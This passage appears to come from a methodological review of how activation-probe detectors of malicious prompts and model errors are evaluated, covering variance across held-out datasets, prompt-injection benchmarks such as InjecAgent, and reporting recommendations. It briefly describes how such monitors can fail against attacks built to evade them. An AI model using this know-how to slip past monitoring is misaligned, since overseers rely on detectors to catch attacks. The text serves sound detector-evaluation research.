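An average over held-out datasets depends heavily on which datasets the researchers include. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained five kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to detect malicious prompts rather than model errors, leaving out each of 29 datasets in turn. Accuracy across the held-out datasets had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the probe. They report a standard deviation of 0.01 for cross-validation, but elsewhere in the paper the figure is 0.01% and refers to AUROC.

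The linear probe, for example, was right on 99.8% of the harmless instructions in Dolly but only 0.4% of the harmless conversations involving software tools in APIGen-MT. None of the other probes exceeded 3% on APIGen-MT.

If the 29 results were independent, a standard deviation of 0.25 would give their average a standard error of

0.25 / √29 = 0.046

so the 95% interval would extend about 9 percentage points in each direction. With only three datasets, as in the test by Mrykhin and Malykh, the same spread would give a standard error of 0.14.

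But the results are not independent. Any two of the 29 versions of a probe share 27 of their 28 training datasets. Some of the test datasets are also closely related. David and colleagues list the same source for Code Exercise and Python-Alpaca, two sets of harmless programming tasks. When they held out one, the other remained in training. All five probes were right on at least 99% of both sets, but these two results are hardly more informative than one.

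If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the standard error for K datasets with standard deviation s is

(s / √K) × √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, it rises from 0.046 to 0.09, as if there were only about eight independent datasets. The true value of ρ is unknown. The formula also assumes that the datasets are a random sample of the data the detector will be used on, but public datasets are not chosen that way.

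Comparisons between detectors are uncertain too. One of the five probes, MultiMax, scores every token of the prompt and keeps the highest values. Its average accuracy over the 29 datasets was 2.7 points higher than the linear probe's, but the standard error of this difference is about 5 points, even if the datasets are treated as independent. Two datasets account for much of the uncertainty:

| Held-out dataset | Linear probe | MultiMax |
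|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent (attacks hidden in the output of tools) | 100.0% | 6.6% |
| xLAM (harmless requests to use tools) | 7.3% | 99.9% |

On InjecAgent and xLAM, the linear probe labelled nearly every prompt malicious and MultiMax labelled nearly every prompt harmless, so the two high scores are not good evidence that either probe could tell these attacks from harmless requests. MultiMax's average lead would have been about 6 points without InjecAgent and would have disappeared without xLAM.

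### What held-out datasets leave untested

Public datasets often share questions, judge models, or ways of producing wrong answers. Fomin points out that this overlap makes a held-out test underestimate how much performance will drop in real use. If the datasets don't resemble real use, the estimate can be wrong in either direction. For example, a hospital's questions may be easier than those in a medical exam, but they may also contain abbreviations that no exam uses. Fomin advises choosing datasets that differ in format and kind of attack.

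A held-out dataset also becomes less useful as researchers reuse it. If they keep whichever design scored best on it, that score can be inflated even though the detector never trained on the dataset. *Grounding Probes* estimated this effect after scoring about 944 configurations on RAGTruth's test set. The team chose the best of 84 combinations on a random half of the test set, scored it on the other half, and repeated this 400 times. Choosing this way overstated AUROC by only 0.002.

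That is reassuring about one source of error, but the check covered only some of the team's choices. Both halves come from RAGTruth, so the check can't detect a design that suits RAGTruth in particular. It also leaves out the choices that other teams made after seeing results on the same data.

The people who wrote a held-out dataset were not trying to defeat the detector being tested. Fomin warns that a detector that performs about as well on held-out datasets as in cross-validation may still miss attacks designed to evade it, and recommends separate tests with attackers who adapt. Ordinary mistakes don't adapt to a detector, but a similar problem can arise when a developer uses one to choose among many answers. The answer with the best score may be a wrong one that the detector misses, and the risk grows with the number of answers.

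### What a paper should report

Stacey et al. and Dubanowska et al. both end their papers by recommending that evaluations include simple baselines and tests on other datasets, but they are guarding against different mistakes.

Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing new detectors with linear probes and with simple rules, such as one based only on the task. Stacey and colleagues suggest a token-probability baseline and a small neural network on a middle layer. Each paper's baselines could miss the problem the other found. A probe can beat the task rule and still do worse than MSP, or beat MSP on pooled data just by recognising the task. All these baselines take little compute, so there is little reason to leave any out.

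Dubanowska and colleagues ask researchers to test transfer by training on one dataset and testing on another, even for methods such as ReDeEP, in which only the settings depend on a dataset. Stacey and colleagues go further, asking for tests on both small and large shifts, with both short and long answers, and for more reports of where detectors fail. Their advice is better because a single transfer test can't show how far a detector generalizes. However, if a detector fails on a large shift where several things changed at once, as in ProbeDrift, researchers can't tell what caused the failure.

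Stacey and colleagues also recommend reusing existing test sets, which makes papers comparable but gives researchers more opportunity to tune their methods to those sets. Using one shared test set and one new one would be a reasonable compromise.

Dubanowska and colleagues make three suggestions that Stacey and colleagues do not. Researchers should define an error precisely, ideally in mathematical terms. They should check that a detector is logically consistent, so that it doesn't accept both a statement and its negation. This check is practical for short statements but much harder for summaries. A detector should also try to mark the wrong part of an answer, which a detector that recognises only the task could not do. Dubanowska and colleagues also advise researchers to look for specific, clearly defined kinds of error instead of all errors at once, as Obeso and colleagues did with invented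 names, dates and citations.

Based on this advice and the problems described above, a paper on a learned detector should report:

- the intended use, and what the researchers held out to match it;
- the definition of an error, and who or what labelled the training and test answers;
- any questions, source texts or answering models that occur in both training and test data;
- the score on each held-out dataset, with its size, its error rate and the in-domain score on the same answers;
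- the scores of token probabilities, a simple middle-layer probe and a rule that uses only the task;
- the spread between datasets, and how many of them come from separate sources;
- how the researchers chose the settings and threshold, and how many versions they scored on the test data.
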